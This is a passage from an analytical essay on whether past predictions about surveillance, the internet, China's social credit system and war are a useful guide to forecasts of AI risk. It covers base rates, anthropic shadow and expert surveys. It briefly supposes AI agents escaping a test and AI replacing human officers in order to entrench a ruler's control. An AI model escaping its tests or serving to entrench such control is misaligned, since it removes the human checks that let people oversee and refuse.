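In August 1975 Senator Frank Church, who was leading an investigation of US intelligence agencies, said that their technology "could enable" a future dictator "to impose total tyranny". He wanted Congress to make sure the agencies stayed within the law.

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the NSA, gave journalists documents showing that the agency was collecting records of most phone calls in the United States. The records contained the numbers, the time and the length of each call, but not the conversation. This was the kind of information Burnham had written about thirty years earlier. The documents also described programmes that collected the content of messages, mainly from foreigners abroad.

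The phone programme was mass surveillance but fell short of total surveillance. In 2012 its analysts started from fewer than 300 phone numbers, but they could follow each number's contacts three steps out. If each number had 75 new contacts, one search could reach about 422,000 numbers (75 × 75 × 75). The US government's privacy board used this example in its January 2014 report and found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation.

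A federal appeals court ruled in May 2015 that the programme was illegal, and Congress ended this bulk collection a month later. Surveillance had some effect on behaviour in the meantime. Jon Penney found that visits to Wikipedia articles about terrorism fell suddenly after June 2013. But the United States did not become a dictatorship, and its courts, press and legislature stopped at least this programme.

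The NSA collected phone records in bulk for about 14 years without a dictatorship following, which counts against only strong versions of the claim that collecting everyone's records soon destroys democracy. If the programme had carried a 20 per cent risk of dictatorship each year, the chance of avoiding one for all 14 years would have been about 4 per cent (0.8 to the power of 14). With a yearly risk of 1 per cent, it would have been about 87 per cent. The outcome makes the 20 per cent estimate look very unlikely but hardly tests the 1 per cent estimate. It does not test Church's warning at all, because no dictator took over.

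Some forecasts about the use of surveillance may look wrong only because the evidence is still secret. In May 2013, most people would have called it unproven, or even paranoid, to say that the NSA was collecting nearly everyone's phone records. A document leaked the next month showed that it was true.

### The microchip, the internet and the hopes of 2011

In a speech in London on 13 June 1989, nine days after the Chinese army crushed the protests in Beijing, former US president Ronald Reagan predicted that "the Goliath of totalitarianism will be brought down by the David of the microchip", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tide of Democracy Sweeping Over China, East Europe, Reagan Says*. He reasoned that technology would make it increasingly hard for states to control what their people learned, but said democracy might take "years or even decades" to arrive in the countries he was discussing.

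Communist governments across Eastern Europe fell within months of Reagan's speech, so part of his forecast came true, but microchips were probably not the reason. Few people in Eastern Europe had computers, and the Soviet decision not to send troops mattered far more. Foreign television did reach most East Germans, but Holger Kern and Jens Hainmueller found in *Opium for the Masses* (2009) that those who could receive it were more satisfied with their government than those who could not. Many apparently watched it for entertainment. In China, the Communist Party is still in power 37 years after the speech. Reagan gave no deadline, so his supporters can always say that China needs more time.

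In his 2000 *Remarks at the Paul H. Nitze School of Advanced International Studies*, President Clinton argued for bringing China into the World Trade Organization. He expected liberty to spread "by cell phone and cable modem", and joked that controlling the internet was like trying to "nail Jell-O to the wall". He also expected private jobs to leave China's government with fewer ways to control people's lives. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Primary Sources from Post-Cold War Engagement with China* treats the speech as the clearest statement of his theory that trade would bring political freedom over time.

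People usually leave out the qualifications when they quote Clinton's joke that controlling the internet in China would be like trying to nail Jell-O to the wall. He also said that joining the World Trade Organization would not create a free society in China overnight or guarantee political reform. He was right that the internet would spread in China, which has gone from 9 million internet addresses, by his count, to more than a billion users. But he was wrong that the government would be unable to control it. China blocks many foreign websites and makes its own companies remove forbidden posts. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found in 2013 that the censors often tolerated criticism of the government but removed posts that might bring people together to act.

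An experiment by Yuyu Chen and David Yang, published in 2019, helps explain why access alone did so little. They gave university students in Beijing free tools to get around the censorship and followed them for 18 months. The tools by themselves did not lead students to read politically sensitive news. When the researchers also temporarily encouraged students to visit foreign news sites, the students kept reading them afterwards, and their political views changed considerably. The results partly support Clinton's theory, but not his assumption that people would look for what their government was hiding.

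Hopes rose again in 2011, when protesters who had organised partly on Facebook helped bring down Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak. Wael Ghonim, a Google employee who ran one of the main protest pages, told CNN, "If you want to liberate a society, just give them the internet." Rulers also fell in Tunisia, Libya and Yemen. But Egypt's army took power in 2013, Libya and Yemen fell into civil war, and Tunisia's elected president suspended parliament in 2021. Ghonim said in a 2015 talk that he had been wrong. Evgeny Morozov had made a better forecast in *The Net Delusion*, published just before Mubarak fell, arguing that authoritarian governments would use the internet too, for propaganda and for tracking their opponents.

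| Prediction | Capability | Use | Effect | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bentham: constant inspection will reform people | Plausible | Wrong: Britain rejected his prison | Not properly tested | No claim |
| Orwell: something like his dictatorship could arrive | Right: devices can watch and listen at home | Partly right, in communist states | Partly right: fear silenced many people | Wrong for the Soviet bloc |
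| Critics of the US data centre: it will become a system of files on everyone | Wrong at first, right later | Not tested: the government dropped the plan | Not tested, but doubtful given Denmark and Sweden | Not tested |
| Westin and Miller: computers will end privacy unless the law restrains them | Right, but decades early | Partly right: agencies and companies built huge databases | Partly right: privacy shrank, despite new laws | No firm claim |
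| Burnham: everyday records will give agencies great power | Right | Right: the NSA collected phone records | Partly right: some self-censorship, but no dictatorship | Not tested |
| Methorst: a population register will help administration and research | Right | Wrong: the occupiers used it too | Wrong: it helped them find people to deport | No claim |
| Reagan: the microchip will defeat totalitarianism | Partly right: information spread, but states could still censor it | Partly right: governments used chips too | Right about Eastern Europe but probably not about the cause; wrong about China so far | No deadline |
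| Clinton: the internet will help to free China | Wrong: the government could control it | Partly right: most people went online, but few sought banned news | Wrong so far | No deadline |
| Ghonim: the internet is enough to liberate a society | Right: it helped protesters to organise | Right, but governments used it too | Partly right: several rulers fell | Mostly wrong |

### China's social credit system

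Western accounts of China's social credit system resemble the earlier warnings, but they claim to describe an existing system. In October 2018 US Vice President Mike Pence called it "an Orwellian system" that China's rulers wanted in place by 2020 to control "virtually every facet of human life". Many news reports described a single score for each citizen, which cameras and algorithms would raise or lower based on their behavior.

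Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School and Vincent Brussee, then at the German research institute MERICS, read the Chinese rules and reported that China had no national score for individuals. Brussee described a loose collection of government records and blacklists that dealt mostly with companies and used little advanced technology. The best-known blacklist covers people who fail to obey a court judgment, usually by not paying a debt. They cannot buy plane tickets or travel on most high-speed trains. By the end of 2018 the authorities had refused 17.5 million attempts to buy plane tickets, although one person could account for several attempts. The case of Lao Duan, the loan defaulter on the Beijing billboard, is more consistent with this kind of blacklist than with a scoring system.

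The mistaken account had some basis. The city of Rongcheng gave each adult resident 1,000 points, then added points for good deeds and deducted them for offences. A company linked to the online retailer Alibaba gave its users a score that brought benefits such as renting without a deposit. Reporters often described the local trial, the commercial score and the court blacklist as one national system.

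Another source of confusion is that "credit" also has its ordinary financial meaning. *China builds world's largest and most comprehensive social credit system*, an article in the Communist Party-controlled newspaper Global Times, reports that the central bank had credit data on 1.16 billion people by the end of 2024. Lenders mainly use this database to check whether people have repaid their debts, as they use credit bureaus elsewhere. The article also describes 23 government measures from 2025 to improve the social credit system. They call for unified rules covering all types of entities and for the system's "deep integration" into social and economic life, so the system could still grow.

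Most of the latest rules do not suggest a move towards scoring citizens. Greenberg Traurig's *China Newsletter* (2026) lists measures that two ministries issued on credit repair, which lets people and companies clear a bad record. Xinhua's *China to set up framework for corporate credit evaluation* (2026) reports that the government announced a framework in April 2026 for evaluating companies' credit, partly to help small businesses get loans. Both sets of rules could still make the blacklists more effective, because standard records make them easier to enforce across the country.

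Pence's prediction about what China would have by 2020 was therefore wrong, but this is weak evidence that the Chinese government exercises little control. The police cameras and lists of petitioners discussed earlier, and the platform in Xinjiang, do not depend on a citizen score, so the people they target would be no freer without the social credit system.

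## What the historical record can say about AI

Sceptics argue that because most earlier warnings that a technology would bring ruinous war or total control were wrong, the warnings about AI are probably wrong too. This follows only if the warnings people remember are a fair sample of all the warnings made, if they failed for reasons that still apply, and if AI resembles the earlier technologies in whatever made those less dangerous than people feared.

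### Which predictions people remember

Two reviews of Freedman's history describe a poor record of predicting war. Neiberg (2018), in *Predicting War*, writes that no one has a good record of predicting the future, "war quite possibly least of all". The Economist's *The best-laid plans* describes past predictions of swift, decisive wars as "rarely correct". But a historian naturally picks influential or instructive cases, so Freedman's examples are a poor basis for estimating how often predictions fail.

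Suppose people make 1,000 forecasts and 300 come true. If the public remembers a fifth of the failures but only a twentieth of the successes, it will recall 140 failures and 15 successes. Forecasters will then seem to be right about 10 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 30 per cent.

Correct predictions are easy to forget because the thing predicted becomes ordinary. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) lists several writers of the 1990s who expected armed loitering drones to destroy large numbers of ground targets by 2020. Such drones are now routine in Ukraine, and few people think of them as a prediction that came true. Failed predictions can also be forgotten. Admirers of Bloch remember his prediction of trench warfare better than his claim that a great war was impossible.

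Some alarms were right. The Spectator's *Ratings war* (2017) calls the two world wars the most anticipated conflicts in history. The first began in 1914, after people had been predicting a great European war for decades. A sceptic who had dismissed those predictions would have been right until then, and in 1913 could have pointed out that no two of Europe's great powers had fought each other since 1871.

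### How often technology forecasts come true

Studies that start from a fixed list of forecasts avoid most of this problem. Kott and Perconti took 81 statements about the military technology of 2020 from five 1990s sources, one of them a novel by a US Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists judged whether each technology existed and gave partial credit for near misses. The forecasts scored 76 per cent on average, with 87 per cent for sensors, computing and cyber warfare and 65 per cent for weapons, vehicles and protection.

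Kott and Perconti also report three earlier studies, by Fye and colleagues, by Albright, and by Parente and Anderson-Parente.

| Study | What people forecast | Years ahead | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kott and Perconti | Military technology | 20–30 | 76% |
| Fye and colleagues | The year of a technical advance | 1–10 | 38–39% |
| Fye and colleagues | The year of a technical advance | 11 or more | 14% |
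| Albright | Technology in 2000, forecast in 1967 | 33 | About 80% for computers and communications, under 50% for other fields |
| Parente and Anderson-Parente | Changes in mental health care | 30 | 72% |

Much of the gap between 14 and 76 per cent probably comes from differences in how the studies scored forecasts. Fye and colleagues required the date to be right to within 30 per cent of the forecast's length, so an advance predicted for 20 years ahead had to arrive between years 14 and 26. Kott and Perconti accepted any predicted advance that existed by the deadline. The 72 per cent represents only 13 correct answers out of 18 about whether something would happen, and someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about one time in 20.

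Kott and Perconti counted a technology as available if it had passed its tests, was on sale or was in use, even experimentally. They chose not to assess whether armies adopted it or how it affected war. They also excluded nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, dropped vague statements, and did not count technologies that forecasters had missed. Their results therefore concern only capability, the first of the four claims in a forecast. Failed forecasts were mostly wrong about use, effect and duration, so the historical record gives little support to the claim that the software will never be good enough, and more to the claim that it will not end civilisation.

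There is less evidence about political forecasts. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues examined predictions made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. Expertise can evidently help with some political questions decades ahead, but it is hard to know beforehand which ones.

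### Warnings that change what happens

Some alarming predictions do not come true because people act on them, as with the American data centre of the 1960s. Neiberg writes that defence officials responded to *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) and *WarGames* (1983) by checking their own systems for the flaws the plots depended on. In *WarGames*, a teenager hacks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. President Reagan saw the film, and the journalist Fred Kaplan traces a 1984 presidential directive on computer security to Reagan's questions about it.

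The world wars are the counterexample, because anticipating them did little to avert them. This may be because a government that fears a war may also fear that its enemy will exploit any restraint, whereas an official who learns of a faulty warning system can repair it without a rival's consent. Warnings should therefore work best against accidents. For AI, they may well reduce the risk of a flash war or of agents escaping a test. They are less likely to stop a ruler who wants lasting control, and who could take ideas from the same warnings. A warning can even help bring about what it predicts, if governments hear that the first country with superintelligence will dominate the world and start to consider attacking the leader.

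If earlier alarms proved false partly because people took them seriously, those false alarms are a poor reason for sceptics to recommend ignoring the current ones.

### Eighty-one years without nuclear war

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. If the risk of nuclear war is r each year, the chance of getting through 81 years without one is (1 − r)⁸¹.

| Yearly risk | Chance of 81 years without nuclear war | Chance of at least one in the next 100 years |
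|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.6% | 99.4% |
| 1% | 44% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 92% | 9.5% |

Someone who initially thought 5 per cent and 1 per cent equally likely should now favour 1 per cent by about 28 to one. The record is therefore strong evidence against the view that nuclear war was almost inevitable. It is very weak evidence for choosing between 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent, favouring the lower figure by only about two to one. Reaching 20 to one would take a record of about 330 years without a nuclear war. Yet risks of 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent imply very different futures, as the last column shows.

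The calculation assumes that the risk was the same every year, which it surely was not. It was probably far higher for a few days in October 1962 than in most of the 1990s. The record mainly limits the average risk over the whole period, so a low average is little reassurance to a country that has just lost its early-warning satellites.

AI has a much shorter record. ChatGPT, which made language models widely known, appeared in November 2022. Even if AI had carried a 5 per cent risk of causing a major war in every year since then, the chance of avoiding one for four years would have been 81 per cent. The absence of such a war is therefore almost no evidence either way.

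### What survivors cannot observe

The nuclear record may also understate the risk of a war that kills everyone, because nobody would have survived such a war to record it. This bias is called an observer selection effect. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argued that people who rely on past frequencies systematically underestimate how often such catastrophes occur. The paper discussed natural disasters, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes, but the same reasoning would apply to a war that ended humanity.

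If 1,000 worlds each had a 5 per cent yearly risk of a nuclear war that kills everyone, and another 1,000 each had a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent, people would remain after 81 years in about 16 of the first group and 922 of the second. All of them would see a history without nuclear war. On the anthropic-shadow view, such a history is no evidence of safety, because anyone alive to examine it must find no such war.

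Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, rejects the claim that this biases estimates from history. One objection is that a person's survival is evidence about the risk, even though they could not have observed the alternative. In the example, someone who knows only that they live in one of the surviving worlds should bet at odds of nearly 60 to one that it is a safer one, because so many more of those survive. Likewise, someone who survives a firing squad because every shooter missed has good reason to suspect that they missed on purpose.

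A defender can reply that nobody was waiting to be placed in one of the 2,000 worlds, and that a person born in 1990 could not have existed in a world that ended in 1962. This reply is less convincing for someone born in 1940, who was already alive when the risk began and could have died. It would be strange if that person and their grandchild had to draw different conclusions from the same history. The objection seems stronger than the reply, although philosophers still disagree about how people should reason from their own existence.

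In any case, the effect is weaker for disasters that many people survive. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, another critique, explains that the supposed bias grows as human survival becomes less likely. If the yearly risk of nuclear war were 1 per cent, about 443 of 1,000 worlds would go 81 years without one. If a war left half the usual number of people alive, about 61 per cent of everyone living in the 1,000 worlds would be in a world that had had no nuclear war. That is closer to the true share of such worlds, 44 per cent, than to the 100 per cent that would result if nobody survived a war. Near misses such as Goldsboro partly avoid the problem, since they leave witnesses whether or not the argument about survival is right.

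This bias hardly applies to total surveillance, which leaves its victims alive. The evidence on surveillance is biased in a different way, because a government with complete control over its people can prevent them from reporting that the prediction came true. Most of the available evidence comes from countries where researchers can publish, from leaks, and from regimes that fell.

### Choosing what to compare AI with

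A base rate depends on the reference class, and AI could belong to several. If AI resembles earlier weapons, it would probably be widely used and kill many people without ending civilisation. If it resembles earlier communication technologies, it would help both governments and their opponents, and its effects would be slower and more mixed than enthusiasts or critics expect. If it resembles earlier bureaucratic tools, it might do little harm for years and then become deadly under a new government, as the Dutch population register did.

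AI has some features of weapons, registers and communication technologies, which makes it easy to pick the class that gives the answer one wants. Choosing a class separately for each claim is better. Weapons are the best guide to whether armies will adopt AI under pressure, and registers are the best guide to whether a later government will misuse data that an earlier one collected. Communication technologies are probably the best guide to how citizens adapt.

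Others say that AI belongs to no existing class. They may be right, but then they have no base rates and must defend every probability by argument alone. Schake blames many mistaken forecasts on linear extrapolation from current data, and thinks accurate forecasts require imagining breaks in the pattern. This criticism applies equally to people who expect AI's capabilities to keep rising at the present rate and to sceptics who expect civilisation's record of survival to continue.

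### Equipping people or replacing them

The best reason to set the precedents aside is that earlier tools equipped the people who made and enforced decisions, while AI might replace them. The Stasi needed people to read its files, and the marchers in Leipzig succeeded because armed men did not move against them. If machines can do those jobs, the many past cases of people refusing to act are a poor guide to what would happen with AI.

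The contrast is one of degree, since a land mine already kills without anyone's decision and a missile crew can do what once took an army. But degree can matter a lot. Suppose an order to fire on a crowd has to pass through 20 officers, any one of whom could stop it, and each has a 5 per cent chance of refusing. The order gets through 36 per cent of the time. If machines replace 18 of the officers and always obey, it gets through 90 per cent of the time. (Real refusals are not independent, because officers watch what their colleagues do.)

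Lasting control would still require AI that obeys the ruler, can also do the technicians' jobs, and is far better than anything the ruler's opponents have. The prediction of war depends instead on whether machines make decisions that people used to have time to reconsider. Even a state that automated its entire army could leave the decision to fight to a cabinet that debates at length.

AI could also make a government less dependent on its workers. *AI-amplified democratic backsliding*, which describes a pilot index of countries' vulnerability, suggests that replacing workers with AI would make countries less dependent on broad income taxes. People have less bargaining power when the state does not need their work or taxes. Oil revenue has already freed some governments from taxing their citizens heavily. Michael Ross found in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) that oil wealth was associated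 with less democratic government, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found no such effect in 2011 when they followed countries over long periods. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and still is. If oil is a fair comparison, the state of a country's institutions when AI arrives may affect its democracy more than AI itself does.

### Effects overstated, capabilities understated

Earlier forecasters often exaggerated what a technology would do to society, but recent forecasters have underestimated what AI would be able to do. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 specialists and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records in earlier contests). By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers, which the institute discusses in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* On four measures of AI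 progress, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 per cent to the results that occurred, and specialists 24.6 per cent. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance and specialists 8.6 per cent.

The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median specialist expected 0.60 million, but the machines removed only 0.01 million. Kott and Perconti's results also suggest that hardware is harder to forecast than information technology. If the pattern holds, software for monitoring a population may arrive sooner than forecast, while the drone armies needed to replace soldiers may take longer than forecast.

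More recent forecasts of AI have also been too low. The institute now regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, industry figures and superforecasters. In late 2025 its median expert expected the best AI model of 2026 to solve 14 per cent of the problems in a hard programming test, and expected models to reach 33 per cent by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed, according to *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and that earlier models had between them already solved three. A second forecast depends less on a small test. In spring 2026 the median expert expected that by the end of the year AI could complete, with 80 per cent reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person 3 hours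 and 24 minutes. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that a model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes by 8 May.

These errors do not show that the same people are underestimating catastrophe. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risks. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. This result is in tension with Schake's complaint about straight-line projections, but many of the questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities over two or three years. Straight-line projections do well on such questions, and they would also have done well in most two-year periods before war broke out in 1914.

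### What forecasters expect now

The institute asked its panel about AI and large-scale harm in May and June 2026, and published the results in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The panel's answers appear in the first four rows below, followed by two estimates from other exercises.

| What people had to forecast | Answer |
|---|---|
| An AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050 | Experts 62%, superforecasters 70%, public 35% |
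| An AI-related catastrophe by 2100 that kills over 10% of humanity within five years, if AI progress is slow | Experts 2% |
| The same catastrophe if AI progress is rapid | Experts 10% |
| At least four of the ten largest economies authoritarian by 2040 (now two), if AI progress is rapid | Experts roughly 25% |
| An existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 | Concerned experts 20%, sceptics 0.12% |
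| A catastrophic outcome from dangerous AI capabilities between 2025 and 2030, if current practices continue | Experts 21.5% |

In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. This is close to the distinction between equipping people and replacing them, and experts think the risk is five times higher in the rapid scenario. But AI also improves faster in that scenario, and panellists often cited the lack of time to adapt, so the factor of five does not measure the effect of replacement alone. Each estimate also assumes that its scenario occurs. Someone who gave rapid progress a one-in-four chance, and treated everything else as slow, would put the risk by 2100 at about 4 per cent.

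The figures of 20 and 0.12 per cent come from *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, in which the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed. The concerned group's estimate was more than 160 times the sceptics'. With so few participants, neither figure represents experts in general, but the gap is a reason not to treat any single number as the expert view.

The last row comes from a survey of 272 experts. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that the experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) puts the highest risk, dangerous capabilities, at 21.5 per cent. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85 per cent. But the risks overlap heavily, and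 one disaster could count under several headings.

"Catastrophic" here can mean more than a million deaths, but also $100 billion in losses, which is under 0.1 per cent of a year's world output. MIT FutureTech's *Severity likelihood heatmap* includes "authoritarian lock-in" and a "total surveillance state" at the same level. The panel's answers look much lower than the MIT survey's because most people quote the panel's question about 10 per cent of humanity. On the panel's question about 50 deaths or $100 billion in losses, experts gave a 62 per cent chance and assigned a quarter of that, or about 16 per cent, to the years up to 2031. That is in the same range as the MIT survey.

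The table has no estimate of the probability that AI will cause a war between states. The panel thought infrastructure failures and cyberattacks were the most likely sources of a harmful AI event, followed by military systems. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, a survey of 111 American national security professionals, reports urgent concern about AI catastrophes and the use of AI in nuclear systems, but this concern is not an estimate of probability.

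The question about authoritarian rule is closer to the control forecast, but it uses the Economist Intelligence Unit's yearly ratings of how countries are governed. So a country could count as authoritarian in 2040 without watching everyone, and be a democracy again by 2045.
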